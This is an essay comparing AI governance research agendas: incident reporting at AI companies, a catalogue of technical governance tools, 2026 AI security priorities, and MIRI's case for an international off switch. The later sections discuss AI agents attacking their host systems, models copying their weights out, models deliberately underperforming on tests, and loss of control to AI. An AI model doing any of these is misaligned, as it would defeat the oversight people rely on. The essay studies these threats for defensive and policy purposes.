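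Avin's scheme for large users of compute shows how the parts connect. The amount of compute a dangerous model needs is a technical parameter. A cloud company is an actor, its ability to refuse a customer is a lever, and public pressure is one way to influence the company. The plan for reports and spot checks is a proposal. However well drafted, the proposal fails if a model that needs very little compute can do great harm. Near-term policy work therefore still depends on some of Dafoe's broad questions.

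By 2023, proposals filled a third of Maas's classification but made up less than a third of the literature. Maas says that most work had tried to reduce uncertainty about the problem, and that there was more organised research on the problem than on concrete proposals. The field had at most begun to shift towards proposals. His review can't show how quickly it was shifting, because he groups publications by subject and not by year. Measuring that would require counting each kind of work by date and finding a way to allow for the large share that was never published.

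### From one question to the evidence: incident reports

For corporate governance, Barnard and Robertson direct readers to a research agenda by Matt Wearden on the companies that develop frontier AI. Wearden covers risk assessments, incident reporting, committees, staff awareness of risk and the duties of senior managers. He asks how these companies can encourage employees to report incidents. Senior managers need these reports because they cannot know everything that happens in a large company. Wearden also wants companies to learn from near misses, in which only luck prevented harm, and sometimes only the employee who saw a near miss knows about it.

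An employee has to recognise an incident, believe that it is safe to report it and expect somebody to act. Wearden's answer to the first of these is a clear definition of what counts as an incident. On the other two, Beri and Baker (2026) provide figures from a study of whistleblowing cases:

- The whistleblower suffered retaliation in 57 to 67 per cent of cases, and whistleblowing harmed career prospects in 43 to 57 per cent.
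- Fear of retaliation, social pressure and doubt that anyone would act were each present in 40 to 80 per cent of cases.
- Only 13 per cent of whistleblowers reported anonymously.
- Whistleblowers tended to turn to more independent, external bodies as time went on.

These results suggest that a company needs to enforce any promise against retaliation and show employees that earlier reports led to action. The study included only people who had spoken up, so it can't show how many kept quiet. The share of anonymous reports was low, perhaps because some people had no anonymous channel or because others thought nobody would believe an unsigned report. Accusing an employer of wrongdoing is also riskier than reporting a near miss, so retaliation for ordinary incident reports may be less common.

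A direct answer requires the reporting rate, which is the share of reportable incidents that employees report. A company knows how many incidents employees reported but usually not how many occurred. An auditor could estimate the total by searching system logs and interviewing staff. Suppose the auditor finds 40 incidents, of which employees had reported 10. The company then introduces a protected reporting channel, and reports double to 20. If the next audit finds 80 incidents, the rate is still 25 per cent, and the extra reports reflect only the extra incidents. Introducing the channel in some teams before others would help separate its effect from other changes.

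Even perfect reporting achieves little if the people who receive it cannot act on it. Wearden wants committees to have the power to stop a company from releasing a model, and perhaps from training one. Events at OpenAI suggest that formal power may not be enough. In a law article on AI start-ups, Fan and Nguyen describe how the board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who then returned to the job and, after changes to the board, later rejoined it. They trace the friction to OpenAI's combination of a nonprofit with a profit-making company, a structure it had justified on safety grounds. The directors had the authority to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last. One case can't show whether a board in a differently organised company would have done better.

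Employees sometimes change a company's decisions by going outside it. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes how Google workers leaked information about Project Maven, which classified drone video for the US Department of Defense, and then signed an open letter against it. Together, the workers and the press influenced Google's managers to leave the project. Research on how employees report concerns should therefore include external channels, even if the company commissioning it would prefer to discuss only internal ones.

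### Precedents and quick feedback

The best reason to work on current decisions is that they can shape later ones. Anderljung wanted the governance of cloud companies to begin with small, clear cases that would set norms, and to expand as people learned more. Precedents can also spread between places. In his project on the "California effect", he notes that California's strict environmental standards for cars spread across the United States. This often happens when companies find it cheaper to make one compliant product than two versions. If AI companies behave the same way, a researcher who improves a Californian bill could affect products sold in many other places.

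Bad precedents can spread too. Anderljung feared that using export controls to monitor cloud computing might tie compute governance too closely to national security and make global cooperation harder. Alex Lintz, who wrote up another project on the 2021 list, asked whether self-governance by companies, such as Facebook's Oversight Board, might keep regulators away. His example of deceptive self-governance was the tobacco industry, which obscured the link between cigarettes and lung cancer. The argument from precedent therefore supports early research more clearly than early action.

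The case also depends on how long policies last. Barnard and Robertson consider this question very important for choosing between interventions, and they single out one paper that makes causal estimates of policy persistence as a model for the field. President Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than 15 months, so an early decision does not always bind later governments.

Researchers who study current decisions can also find out sooner whether they were right, since a rule made now may succeed or fail within a year or two. In 2020 NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, required authors to discuss the broader impact of their work. For 2021 the organisers replaced this requirement with a checklist on which authors could answer that they had not discussed negative effects. In the list compiled by Anderljung and Carlier, Toby Shevlane suggested interviewing the organisers, which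 a student could have begun that summer, to find out why they changed the rule and whether it had made researchers think about possible harms.

This quick feedback mostly shows whether people adopt a rule. It takes much longer to learn whether the rule prevents rare disasters. Barnard and Robertson could not find good empirical work on how changes in liability law affect accident rates in industries such as oil, where accidents are large but infrequent. If evidence is lacking for an industry as old as oil, a few years of experience with AI rules will not provide much evidence either.

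### Research on the policy calendar

Researchers who start from current decisions may let officials and companies choose their questions. Barnard and Robertson ask when civil society groups should engage with European standard-setting and whether AI safety organisations should have documents ready by specific dates. These are sensible questions for an organisation that wants influence, but a small research group could spend most of its year answering consultations.

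LawAI's *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* shows both the value and the drawback of such work. LawAI published it before a US Supreme Court ruling, due by the end of June 2024, on whether courts should defer to federal agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. The post was useful because the ruling could affect any agency that regulated AI, and few people had written about the implications. But the Court's timetable largely determined the post's subject and deadline.

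Questions tied to current policy can also become less important when the policy changes. Barnard and Robertson wanted to know whether the US Department of Homeland Security could improve, partly because Biden's order had given it an important role in AI regulation. They expected that role to continue, but the order ended, probably about a year after they wrote, which removed one of the main reasons for studying the question.

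Career paths may also draw researchers towards decisions that governments and companies face now. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* records that people from its training programmes had gone on to jobs in government bodies, AI companies and civil society organisations. These moves give researchers a better idea of what decision-makers need. The prospect of such jobs could also discourage junior researchers from asking questions that a future employer would dislike, although this would be hard to measure.

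The lists contain no direct answer to this objection, but some of their suggestions weaken it. Anderljung suggests judging the steps cloud companies could take partly by whether they help build a system that could cope with transformative AI. That test would rule out work whose only merit is that a committee wants it now. Barnard and Robertson's questions about track records also stay relevant longer than the laws that prompted them, because a good estimate of how far voluntary standards reduce accidents would be useful to any government.

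Barnard and Robertson also keep some long-run questions and look for present evidence on them, as in the comparison between octopuses and digital minds. They warn that work on strategy and forecasting easily becomes vague, and encourage junior researchers who choose it to look especially hard for a solid method. This advice guards against idle speculation, but it could also exclude important problems that have no good method yet.

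Other people were writing about those problems at the same time. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) considers how to govern a world in which AI speeds up technological growth by a factor of 30 or more. *Possible directions in AI ideal governance research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists 20 questions on making better positive plans for AI development. A field can safely have many people working to official deadlines if enough others do not. That division of labour doesn't help a small organisation that has to choose one kind of work, and it fails if funders and new researchers all prefer questions with a deadline.

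## The case for building technical tools for governance

Officials sometimes write rules that depend on tools nobody has built. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) must notify the European Commission without delay. If the company does not, the Commission needs another way to find out. *Position* reported in 2024 that no method existed for verifying whether someone was training a large model. Some researchers therefore want the field to put more of its effort into engineering.

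### Rules without the means to enforce them

*Position* compares five official texts with the state of technical research. They are the AI Act, President Biden's executive order, the White House's non-binding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022), and Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms (2021) and on deepfakes and other synthetic content (2022). Compute is one of four areas in which the texts ask for more than engineers can deliver. The other three are:

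- *Data.* The AI Act says that datasets for high-risk systems should have "the appropriate statistical properties", with attention to bias. Researchers have no generally accepted definition of fairness that would say which properties those are.
- *Models.* European and American texts require developers to test powerful models for risks. For many risks no test existed yet.
- *Output.* The Chinese rules tell recommendation services to promote mainstream values and "actively transmit positive energy". Methods for steering a model towards chosen values work only some of the time, and users can get round them.

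Some of these gaps are more technical than others. Engineers may well invent a way to detect a large training run, but nobody will find the correct definition of fairness by experiment.

*Position* also argues that governments lack people who understand the technology. According to American figures published in 2017, fewer than 1 per cent of new AI PhDs took government jobs, while more than 65 per cent went to companies. In the case of the Boeing 737, engineers at the Federal Aviation Administration did not fully understand the flight-control software later implicated in fatal crashes, so it passed as low-risk and was not examined more closely. Better testing tools would have helped little if nobody at the regulator saw a reason to use them.

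*Position* ends with a promise to publish a research agenda on the missing tools. Three of its four authors then worked on the catalogue by Reuel and colleagues, published in July 2024.

### How technical work can help

Reuel and colleagues describe three ways technical work can help governance, which they call identifying, informing and enhancing. Technical work can identify where governments need to act. For instance, someone who tracks progress in video generation can predict the risk from deepfakes before they become common.

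Technical work can inform a choice between policies, because technical details may determine how well each works. For example, a government might check AI systems before release or punish harm afterwards, but punishment will work badly if investigators cannot trace a fake video to the model that made it.

Technical tools can also *enhance* governance options by making rules enforceable. Outside auditors often have only black-box access, meaning they can send a model inputs and see its outputs but cannot look inside. More reliable black-box tests would make audits more thorough and safety requirements easier to enforce.

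Identifying problems and informing decisions require little more than someone in government who can understand the research. Enhancing governance options is harder, because a developer, chip maker or cloud company usually has to install something or provide access, and may not want to.

### Six capacities and four targets

The rows of the catalogue's grid are capacities, and its columns are targets, the parts of an AI system to which people apply those capacities. Reuel and colleagues adapted the targets from categories Bommasani and colleagues published in 2023, and *Position* had already used almost the same four headings to sort legal requirements. They relied more on judgement for the capacities, choosing the six clusters of work they believe are most important, and they say that the six overlap and do not cover everything.

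Pairing four capacities with the four targets gives sixteen cells, which contain 32 of the 38 problem areas. The table lists one question from each cell, with that cell's number of problem areas in brackets.

| | Data (7) | Compute (8) | Models and algorithms (10) | Deployment (7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment (9) | Which items in a dataset are unlawful or harmful? | Which kinds of chip matter for training advanced AI? | Has a test found most of a model's weaknesses? | How does a system affect society once people use it? |
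| Access (5) | How can auditors study a dataset without exposing private information? | How should researchers share public computing resources? | How much of a model does an auditor need to see? | How can researchers study user logs without identifying anyone? |
| Verification (8) | Did a developer train this model on this dataset? | Where is an exported chip now? | Did a developer really carry out the training it claims? | Is the model in use the one that auditors examined? |
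| Security (10) | How can a developer stop users from extracting training data? | How can a chip resist tampering? | How can a developer protect a model from theft? | Can a model resist retraining for harmful uses? |

The remaining six problem areas belong to operationalization and ecosystem monitoring, which apply to all four targets. Operationalization means turning principles and legal requirements into technical procedures or standards. Ecosystem monitoring means tracking how AI development and its effects change over time.

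One open problem for each capacity shows the range of the work:

- *Assessment: testing a model efficiently.* A tester would ideally try every possible input. The older language model GPT-2 had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), so a string of only 20 tokens could take about 50,000²⁰, or 10⁹⁴, different forms. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ particles. Testers therefore search where they expect trouble, and even the automated methods need a lot of human guidance.
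- *Access: studying real use.* To see how a system affects its users, researchers need records of actual conversations, which may contain private information. Reuel and colleagues knew of no provider that had made such records widely available. They suggest learning from OpenSAFELY, a British platform on which researchers can analyse patients' health data without seeing the raw records.
- *Verification: proving that users get the audited model.* A developer could load a system into secure enclaves, computers whose hardware protects the program they run. After an audit, the enclaves would issue a certificate for that exact version, and a public registry would store it. Each later answer to a user would carry a certificate too, and any change to the system would make the two differ. However, developers may change their systems more often than auditors can examine them, and running everything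 in enclaves takes a lot of extra computing.
- *Security: requiring joint consent to run a model.* Several parties could each hold a share of every parameter, the numbers that a model learns in training, so that none of them could run the model alone. For a parameter with the value 7, one party might hold 112 and the other −105. Known ways of computing on encrypted or divided values slow a model down about a hundredfold.
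- *Operationalization: correcting a system already in use.* A developer needs a procedure for deciding when to restrict or withdraw a model after release. Data on how often people attack such systems would help in designing one.
- *Ecosystem monitoring: measuring environmental costs.* Data centres use large amounts of electricity, and water for cooling. A government that wants to give more researchers access to computing has to weigh that benefit against the environmental cost.

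### A novelist's right to opt out

Suppose that a novelist has a legal right to keep her books out of training data. To exercise it, she depends on four of the capacities in turn:

1. *Someone has to find the book.* This is a problem of assessment. A developer can find an exact copy by matching text, while altered copies need looser methods, similar to the fingerprinting that YouTube uses to identify copyrighted video. The search may cover tens of terabytes. One public dataset of English text, FineWeb, holds 45. Licence labels are an unreliable guide, because people who combine datasets often misstate them.
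2. *An outsider has to be able to check.* The novelist may not trust the developer's own search. The developer may refuse to hand over data that were expensive to collect, or that would reveal its knowing use of illegal copies. One compromise lets an auditor propose a query for the developer to approve, and then shows the auditor only the result.
3. *The auditor has to know that the dataset is the right one.* A developer could train on one dataset and show the auditor another. In 2023 Choi and colleagues proposed a protocol with which a developer can prove that training on dataset *D* produced the weights *W*, the full set of a model's parameters. The developer has to reveal its data, weights and code to the verifier, and the protocol can miss small additions to the data. A single novel would be a very small addition.
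4. *The developer has to remove the book's influence.* If training has already taken place, the developer can try *machine unlearning*, which aims to cancel the effect of particular data on a finished model. If the method removes too little, the model may still know the plot in another language. If it removes too much, the model may lose harmless knowledge as well.

Reuel and colleagues note that compliance with an opt-out right depends on identifying copyrighted samples in datasets. A writer could avoid the need for dataset access by hiding a statistical mark in her text before publishing it, then looking for traces of the mark in a model's behaviour. Such methods are not yet robust.

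A model blocked from repeating a book word for word could still produce the same content with slight rewording. In one experiment, protecting particular items of training data exposed others that had been safe.

Better engineering could improve every step, but software cannot decide how much similarity amounts to infringement, because that depends on copyright law and on what the developer intends to do with the text. The example supports the argument for technical work, but also shows that engineers need a court or legislature to tell them what to look for.

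### The catalogue and the 2018 agenda

Reuel and colleagues say earlier overviews, such as Dafoe's, focus mainly on socio-political problems, including inequality, job losses, shifts in national power and races to develop AI. They treat these problems as reasons for technical work. For example, a race that sacrifices safety could create a need for security mechanisms designed with governance in mind. They likewise respond to calls for accountability from the OECD and the G7 by proposing work on audits that others can verify and on tracing where data came from.

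Dafoe had asked more technical questions than this account suggests. One was how to inspect a system without learning its trade secrets, which he raised as an obstacle to agreement between rivals. The catalogue by Reuel and colleagues includes a possible answer, which is to combine secure hardware with divided computation so that an evaluator could test a model without holding its unencrypted weights. They turn Dafoe's question into a project that a cryptographer could begin.

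They propose a mechanism to address a race, but their grid has no cell for research on the political question of what would persuade competitors to install it. Some security tools might also just help the leader keep its lead. Whether that would be good or bad depends on whether Dafoe's conjecture about small margins is right.

The catalogue leaves out most work that directly makes AI safer, work that makes it more capable, government use of AI, and the use of AI to defend people against harm from other AI. Reuel and colleagues decided against making organisational processes a fifth target because the difficulties there are mostly non-technical. That excludes processes such as a company's internal procedure for approving a release, and most of the questions about incident reports and committees that Wearden focused on.

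The boundary with safety research is the hardest to maintain. A model that resists retraining for harmful purposes is presumably safer. The catalogue includes the problem of building such models because a solution would let developers publish model weights with less risk, which would give policymakers more options. Reuel and colleagues concede that much of their work on security could equally count as safety research. Only Reuel and Bucknall, of the paper's 33 authors, endorse everything in it, so the others may not all accept these boundaries.

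### Warnings about technical solutions

Reuel and colleagues warn against *techno-solutionism*, the habit of relying on technical fixes alone for complex social problems, many of which are disagreements about values. They write that solving every problem in their catalogue would not solve AI governance. Many of the tools they discuss are hypothetical, and they do not claim that anyone can build them. They also note that including the countries AI affects in international decisions about it may need mostly non-technical solutions.

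These statements are a good answer to the charge that Reuel and colleagues think engineering is enough, but a weaker answer to the concern that their catalogue will draw money and talent to the wrong tools. They stay neutral on particular policies, yet they argue that progress on their list can make governance more robust "on net" without comparing the benefits with the harms. The Chinese rule on "positive energy" shows why that comparison matters. *Position* lists weak control over a model's output as a gap between regulation and technology, but research that closed this gap would also make state censorship more effective.

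Hardware that reports large training runs to a regulator could also let a government watch people who use the same chips for legitimate purposes. As a partial remedy, Reuel and colleagues suggest limiting the regulator's powers through the design of the chips. For instance, a chip could release information only when its owner chooses to prove something, and allow no remote monitoring or control. This is more useful than a general warning because it changes what the regulator can do. However, the protection may not last. Their catalogue also lists, as an open question, how to update a chip's governance software while the chip is running, and whoever controls the updates could later use them to widen the regulator's powers.

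Some of the tools conflict. Auditors want deeper access to models because black-box tests can give misleading results and reveal little about the cause of a fault, but every extra form of access may help a thief. Researchers have already worked out one internal dimension of commercial models from the detailed scores the models assign to possible next words. It is unclear how serious this threat is in practice, so nobody can yet say how much an auditor's access would weaken security.

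LAION-5B, a dataset of links to images, presents another conflict because some of the images are harmful. If its maintainers delete the harmful links openly, anyone who compares the old and new versions can learn where to find the images. If they delete the links secretly, outsiders can no longer check what changed. Reuel and colleagues call for managing such tensions carefully, but they don't say who should manage them or what counts as a fair balance.

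### How experts ranked the priorities in 2026

Reuel and colleagues did not rank the problems they identified. In *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked experts which projects should come first in one part of the field, the overlap between AI and cybersecurity. The resulting agenda has 18 priority areas under four themes: strategy and policy (five), cooperation between government and companies (four), security engineering (five), and AI agents (four).

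The agenda does not cite the catalogue, but the two share several priorities, including tamper-resistant hardware and *confidential computing*, the use of secure enclaves to protect data and models while a computer is working on them. This agreement is not wholly independent, because Sella Nevo, a senior author of the 2026 agenda, was the lead author of a 2024 study on protecting model weights that the catalogue cites repeatedly.

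The selection had four main steps:

1. Researchers from the research organisation RAND and from Irregular, an AI security company, interviewed five of the 30 experts they had invited, and drew up a preliminary list of 60 projects.
2. Fourteen people met at a workshop, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They added ideas and rated the importance of each project from 1 to 5.
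3. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take.
4. Two researchers searched public sources for existing work on each project, and counted only efforts large enough to make substantial progress.

Gekker and colleagues then calculated cost-effectiveness as follows:

*cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))*

A project with an importance of 40 and an effort of 4 would score 10 if nobody was working on it, and 1 if nine serious efforts already existed. The formula assumes that every effort contributes an equal share of the benefit.

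| Priority area | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Permission frameworks for AI agents | 46.00 | 0.03 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Protocols for auditing the security of companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Public hub of security guidance and tools | 8.75 | 2.29 |

The exact order deserves little weight. Before averaging, Gekker and colleagues converted the ratings 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions they had given participants. On this scale, a few top ratings can outweigh a consensus. A project that all ten members of a panel rate 4 scores 10, while one that three members rate 5 and seven rate 3 scores 30.7, despite its lower average on the original scale. With 14 people voting, changing one rating from 4 to 5 adds about 6.4 points, more than the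 gap between first and fifth place on the importance list.

The broader pattern is probably more reliable. The projects experts considered most important tended to be expensive and complicated, while the most cost-effective were often shared resources and procedures. Given the same results, a funder with a small budget and a government with a large one could reasonably choose different work.

Commercial interests are a further reason for caution. Irregular sells red-teaming, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses, and the agenda recommends specifications for elite red-teaming. Irregular's staff also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents. Gekker and colleagues disclose these interests, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for their influence on the method and the recommendations.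 These precautions reduce the risk of bias, but a differently recruited group might still have proposed other projects.

Half of the 18 areas concern policy or coordination, and the project with the highest importance score requires no new technology. In that project, the American government would decide how to respond if another state stole or sabotaged an American company's AI. Gekker and colleagues explain that even where a technical fix exists, cost, distribution and a lack of organisational capacity can delay its use. This is a practical reason not to treat tools and institutions as separate research programmes.

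### Controls on AI agents

An *AI agent* is a system that carries out a task over many steps with little human involvement, often by acting directly on other software. The 2024 catalogue had one problem area devoted to agents. In it, Reuel and colleagues asked mainly how to test agents, how groups of them might behave, and how to identify the agent responsible for a harm. The 2026 agenda has a whole theme on controlling what agents can do.

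Permissions rank third in importance. Companies often require a second person to approve sensitive actions. Gekker and colleagues argue that this safeguard weakens when agents replace the people, because agents trained on similar data are likely to make the same mistakes and fall for the same tricks. Sending every request to a human is no better if the reviewer gets tired and approves everything. The researchers propose giving each agent a temporary identity with permission for one task only, so that it does not inherit all the permissions of the person who started it. Another proposal would let agents proceed provisionally and undo their actions if a reviewer refuses, but designers would have to know in advance which actions are reversible.

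A second area is a framework for managing an agent's risks for as long as it is in use. Certain abilities, such as changing a system's configuration or creating further agents, would trigger extra supervision. Testers would examine long sequences of decisions under difficult conditions, such as conflicting goals, because steps that are harmless individually can still lead to a bad outcome together.

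The agenda also calls for detailed study of how an agent might attack the computers that run it, whether on its own or under an outsider's direction. Gekker and colleagues want machine-learning researchers and cybersecurity specialists to study this together. A group with only one kind of expertise may describe the threat too vaguely to act on, or too narrowly to anticipate how it will change.

Formal verification, the last of the four areas, shows most clearly how the technical approach had developed. *Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a system will always behave in a specified way. Reuel and colleagues discussed applying it to AI models, but warned that many methods become too complex to use on the largest ones. Gekker and colleagues would apply it to the networks and software around the model, and expect AI coding tools to make the proofs easier to produce.

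Engineers might prove that a network connection can never send out more than a fixed amount of data each day. If the limit were one gigabyte and a model's weights took up one terabyte, an agent would need almost three years to copy them out through that connection. The proof would not cover other routes, such as an employee with a hard drive, and the limit would not stop the agent from sending a short but damaging message.

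## The case for preparing an international halt

A chip that reports its location could help a regulator find an unlicensed data centre, help the United States stay ahead of China, or help several governments stop frontier AI development together. Reuel and colleagues leave the choice between such uses to others, whereas Barnett and Scher start from support for an international halt and look for the research that would make one possible.

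They wrote their agenda as members of MIRI's Technical Governance Team and present it as the team's view, not the whole institute's. MIRI, founded in 2000, began with technical research on AI safety and turned towards policy and public communication only in mid-2023.

### Four scenarios and their risks

Barnett and Scher describe four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and assess each against four risks. *Loss of control* means AI systems take power from humanity in pursuit of goals nobody intended. Barnett and Scher think this would probably end in human extinction. *Misuse* covers catastrophes that people cause with AI, for example by making biological weapons. *War* means a conflict over AI between great powers. *Bad lock-in* means harmful conditions become permanent, as under a stable worldwide dictatorship.

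| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, which they say follow mainly from their general descriptions of the scenarios. They attach no probabilities to "low", "mid" or "high".

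**Off switch and halt.** Governments first build an *off switch*, the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. They might use it after a frightening accident or before one. An emergency response would come first if, say, a system had copied itself out of its developer's computers. A pause of months or years would follow, and then a moratorium that could last decades. Narrow systems for biology or medicine could continue. The scenario needs broad agreement between governments and a long *breakout time*, the time a country would need to build a dangerous system in breach of the rules. The questions include:

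- If an American president wanted to halt AI development tomorrow, which legal powers could he use?
- How many false alarms should governments accept to avoid acting too late?
- How widely could advanced AI spread before an off switch stopped working?

**US national project.** The American government takes control of AI development at home, keeps the technology from rivals and races to build *superintelligence*, AI that far surpasses people in every strategically important activity. It then uses its advantage to stop other countries' projects. Barnett and Scher oppose this plan but think that the government may well try it. Their historical comparisons are the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, each of which cost about half a per cent of American GDP in its peak years. They list seven ways the project could fail, including the loss of the American lead, war, misaligned AI and a seizure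 of power by the people in charge. Any one of the seven would defeat its aims. If the project had an independent 90 per cent chance of avoiding each, it would avoid them all less than half the time. The questions include:

- How can the United States measure its lead if a rival's models deliberately do badly in tests?
- Which safety research should the project have ready for AI systems to carry out?
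- How would the project's leaders realise that their strategy was too dangerous?

**Light-touch regulation.** Companies stay in charge, with some government help on security. This is close to the situation in which Barnett and Scher wrote, and it alarms China less than a military project would. They see three ways it could end tolerably: American companies gain the dominance that the national project seeks, defensive technology keeps pace with new weapons, or the United States and China agree to watch each other while development continues slowly. Each of these endings requires that making AI safe turns out to be fairly easy. The questions include:

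- How can companies race less without breaking competition law?
- What should developers have to tell the government and the public?

**Threat of sabotage.** Countries hold one another back by threatening to disrupt rival AI projects, as Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Security at each project has to be strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough to let rival states see in and interfere. The questions include:

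- Would leaders really destroy a data centre in peacetime?
- Will sabotage stop working as each victim repairs the weakness that an attacker used?

Barnett and Scher expect a mix of these scenarios, and many of their questions are about moving from one to another. For example, a national project that lost confidence in its plan could redirect its resources to enforcing a halt.

### From the danger to the off switch

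Barnett and Scher's argument has six steps:

1. Developers will probably build AI capable of catastrophe within years or decades, perhaps in the 2020s.
2. Nobody knows how to give such systems the right goals, or how to check which goals they have. Finding out may take decades.
3. Every path on which development continues therefore carries an unacceptable risk. Racing makes it worse, because it leaves too little time to notice problems and solve them.
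4. Some of what a halt requires has to exist well before anyone needs it, and a halt that starts too late is useless.
5. Governments should therefore build an off switch now, although there is not yet enough political will for a halt.
6. When the will exists, they should use it, and resume development only when they have good reason to expect no catastrophe.

The fifth step is a much weaker claim than the sixth. A government could build an off switch without ever using it, and the same monitoring would help against terrorists and other rogue users. Barnett and Scher think it should be uncontroversial that humanity ought to be able to stop if it decides to. MIRI's *Summary*, which describes the situation as of April 2026, recommends starting with the off switch if a halt is not yet politically feasible, but presents a global halt as the only sufficient response.

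### Testing the premises

In an appendix, Barnett and Scher list the assumptions that, if badly wrong, would change their plans. One is that AI will go from roughly human ability to superhuman ability in less than a decade. Some people in the industry have since expressed similar concerns about speed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically fast since roughly that summer. He runs Anthropic, a leading developer, so he is well informed but has a commercial interest in how powerful AI is thought to be. The case for an off switch depends less on when the danger arrives than the case for an early halt. If the danger were thirty years away, governments could still start preparing, although monitoring equipment designed for today's chips might be obsolete by then.

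The difficulty of alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the intended goals, matters more. Barnett and Scher assume alignment is hard and refer readers elsewhere for the full argument. Their claim that nobody would win a race also depends on this assumption, since a misaligned superintelligence would be equally deadly whether it came from America or China. If an American developer could align its system and a dictatorship would use the same technology to dominate others, it would matter a great deal who came first.

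Amodei holds roughly that opposing view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed probability of disaster and argues that the risk depends on how people build and govern it. In a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), he says he believes that safe AI is possible and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts his optimism more than he argues for it. In its own text, the agenda likewise asserts its pessimism more than it argues for it.

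Unresolved disagreement about alignment is a stronger argument for the off switch than for a halt. If experts cannot tell whether the next system will be controllable, a way to stop is valuable to all of them. But stopping for decades would also do harm. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and a long halt could delay other cures even if narrow medical AI continued. Barnett and Scher list slower benefits among the drawbacks of a halt but do not include them in their risk ratings.

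On those ratings, a halt does at least as well as every alternative on all four risks, so readers who care mostly about war and readers who care mostly about extinction would both choose it. The ranking is less secure than it looks, because Barnett and Scher rate the halt on the assumption that governments have managed to put it in place, and mention separately that this would be difficult.

Suppose that continued development carries a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe and a working halt carries 5 per cent. If an attempt to arrange a halt has a one in ten chance of success, and failure leaves the risk at 50 per cent, the overall risk is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 50 = 45.5 per cent. The attempt lowers the risk by only 4.5 percentage points, whereas a halt that was certain to work would lower it by 45. A modest safety measure that was certain to pass could reduce the risk as much as the attempt does. A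 failed attempt could also increase the risk, for instance if careful countries stopped and careless ones did not. Barnett and Scher say they weighed how likely each scenario is against how much research on it could help, but they give no figures that would let a reader check the result.

The three-point scale also hides differences in severity. A "high" risk of war and a "high" risk of extinction look alike in the table, though people might recover from the war. This would matter most to a government that could not secure a halt and had to choose between the remaining paths.

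### Whether a halt is feasible

Barnett and Scher call feasibility their most important assumption. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals as cases where countries jointly gave up a destructive technology. They admit that these precedents are weaker than they would like, because such bans often concern technologies with modest short-term benefits, whereas AI promises large economic and military gains. A ban on AI would also need more monitoring, since the data centres that train dangerous systems have many harmless uses.

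A country that secretly broke the halt might overtake the ones that kept to it. Barnett and Scher propose lengthening the breakout time, for example by dismantling the supply chain for AI chips, which would make cheating slower and easier to detect. This would also require far more of governments than inspections do, because they would have to give up factories they had spent years and fortunes building. Better algorithms could also let developers build a dangerous system with fewer chips, so inspectors would have to watch more of the world's computers. Barnett and Scher therefore want research on other means of control, such as giving AI experts reasons to work on something else, as programmes after the Cold War did for Soviet nuclear scientists.

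The plan to build the off switch before there is political will is hard to carry out internationally, because the treaties, shared monitoring and perhaps new institutions it needs all depend on political will. Barnett and Scher say that winning over the important decision-makers is the hardest part. Their partial answer is a minimal off switch that works only within the United States, which one government could build. It would be useful in an emergency at an American company but could not stop development anywhere else.

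### Whether the off switch is only a precaution

Governments could abuse an off switch to shut down competitors or political opponents, and hackers or a misaligned AI system might take it over. Barnett and Scher want several countries to control it under a treaty with the same obligations for everyone. They argue convincingly that this would be less dangerous than control by the winner of a race. It is less clear that shared control would be safer than leaving power spread among companies, and they give the halt and light-touch regulation the same rating for bad lock-in.

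Many of the measures needed for a halt would also help the United States win an AI race. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that export controls and better protection for model weights serve both purposes. They also ask how to concentrate more AI development in the United States, because a government can more easily stop projects on its own territory. A Chinese official could reasonably see such measures as preparation for American dominance, especially if the United States strengthened its position before offering to share control. Building an off switch could then provoke the race it is meant to prevent, so governments may need to negotiate shared monitoring early, even if it would be simpler to begin at home.

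### What returned from 2018 and what was new

Three of the four risks that Barnett and Scher use are close to Dafoe's sources of catastrophe: misaligned systems, great-power war and lasting authoritarian rule. They add misuse by terrorists and other malicious actors. They treat competition, which Dafoe feared would erode human values, as something that makes the other dangers worse. They also return to Dafoe's method of starting from an imagined future. The off switch has a precursor in "conditional stabilization", one of the desiderata in his agenda.

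Dafoe had considered stopping AI progress politically infeasible and offered no single plan. Barnett and Scher have a preferred outcome, which gives them a reason to rank questions. The questions they mark as especially important, with their sub-questions, make up about 40 per cent of the list. Barnett and Scher also note when a project suits officials or AI companies better than independent researchers. For instance, only officials are likely to know which private channels could calm a dispute over a suspected violation.

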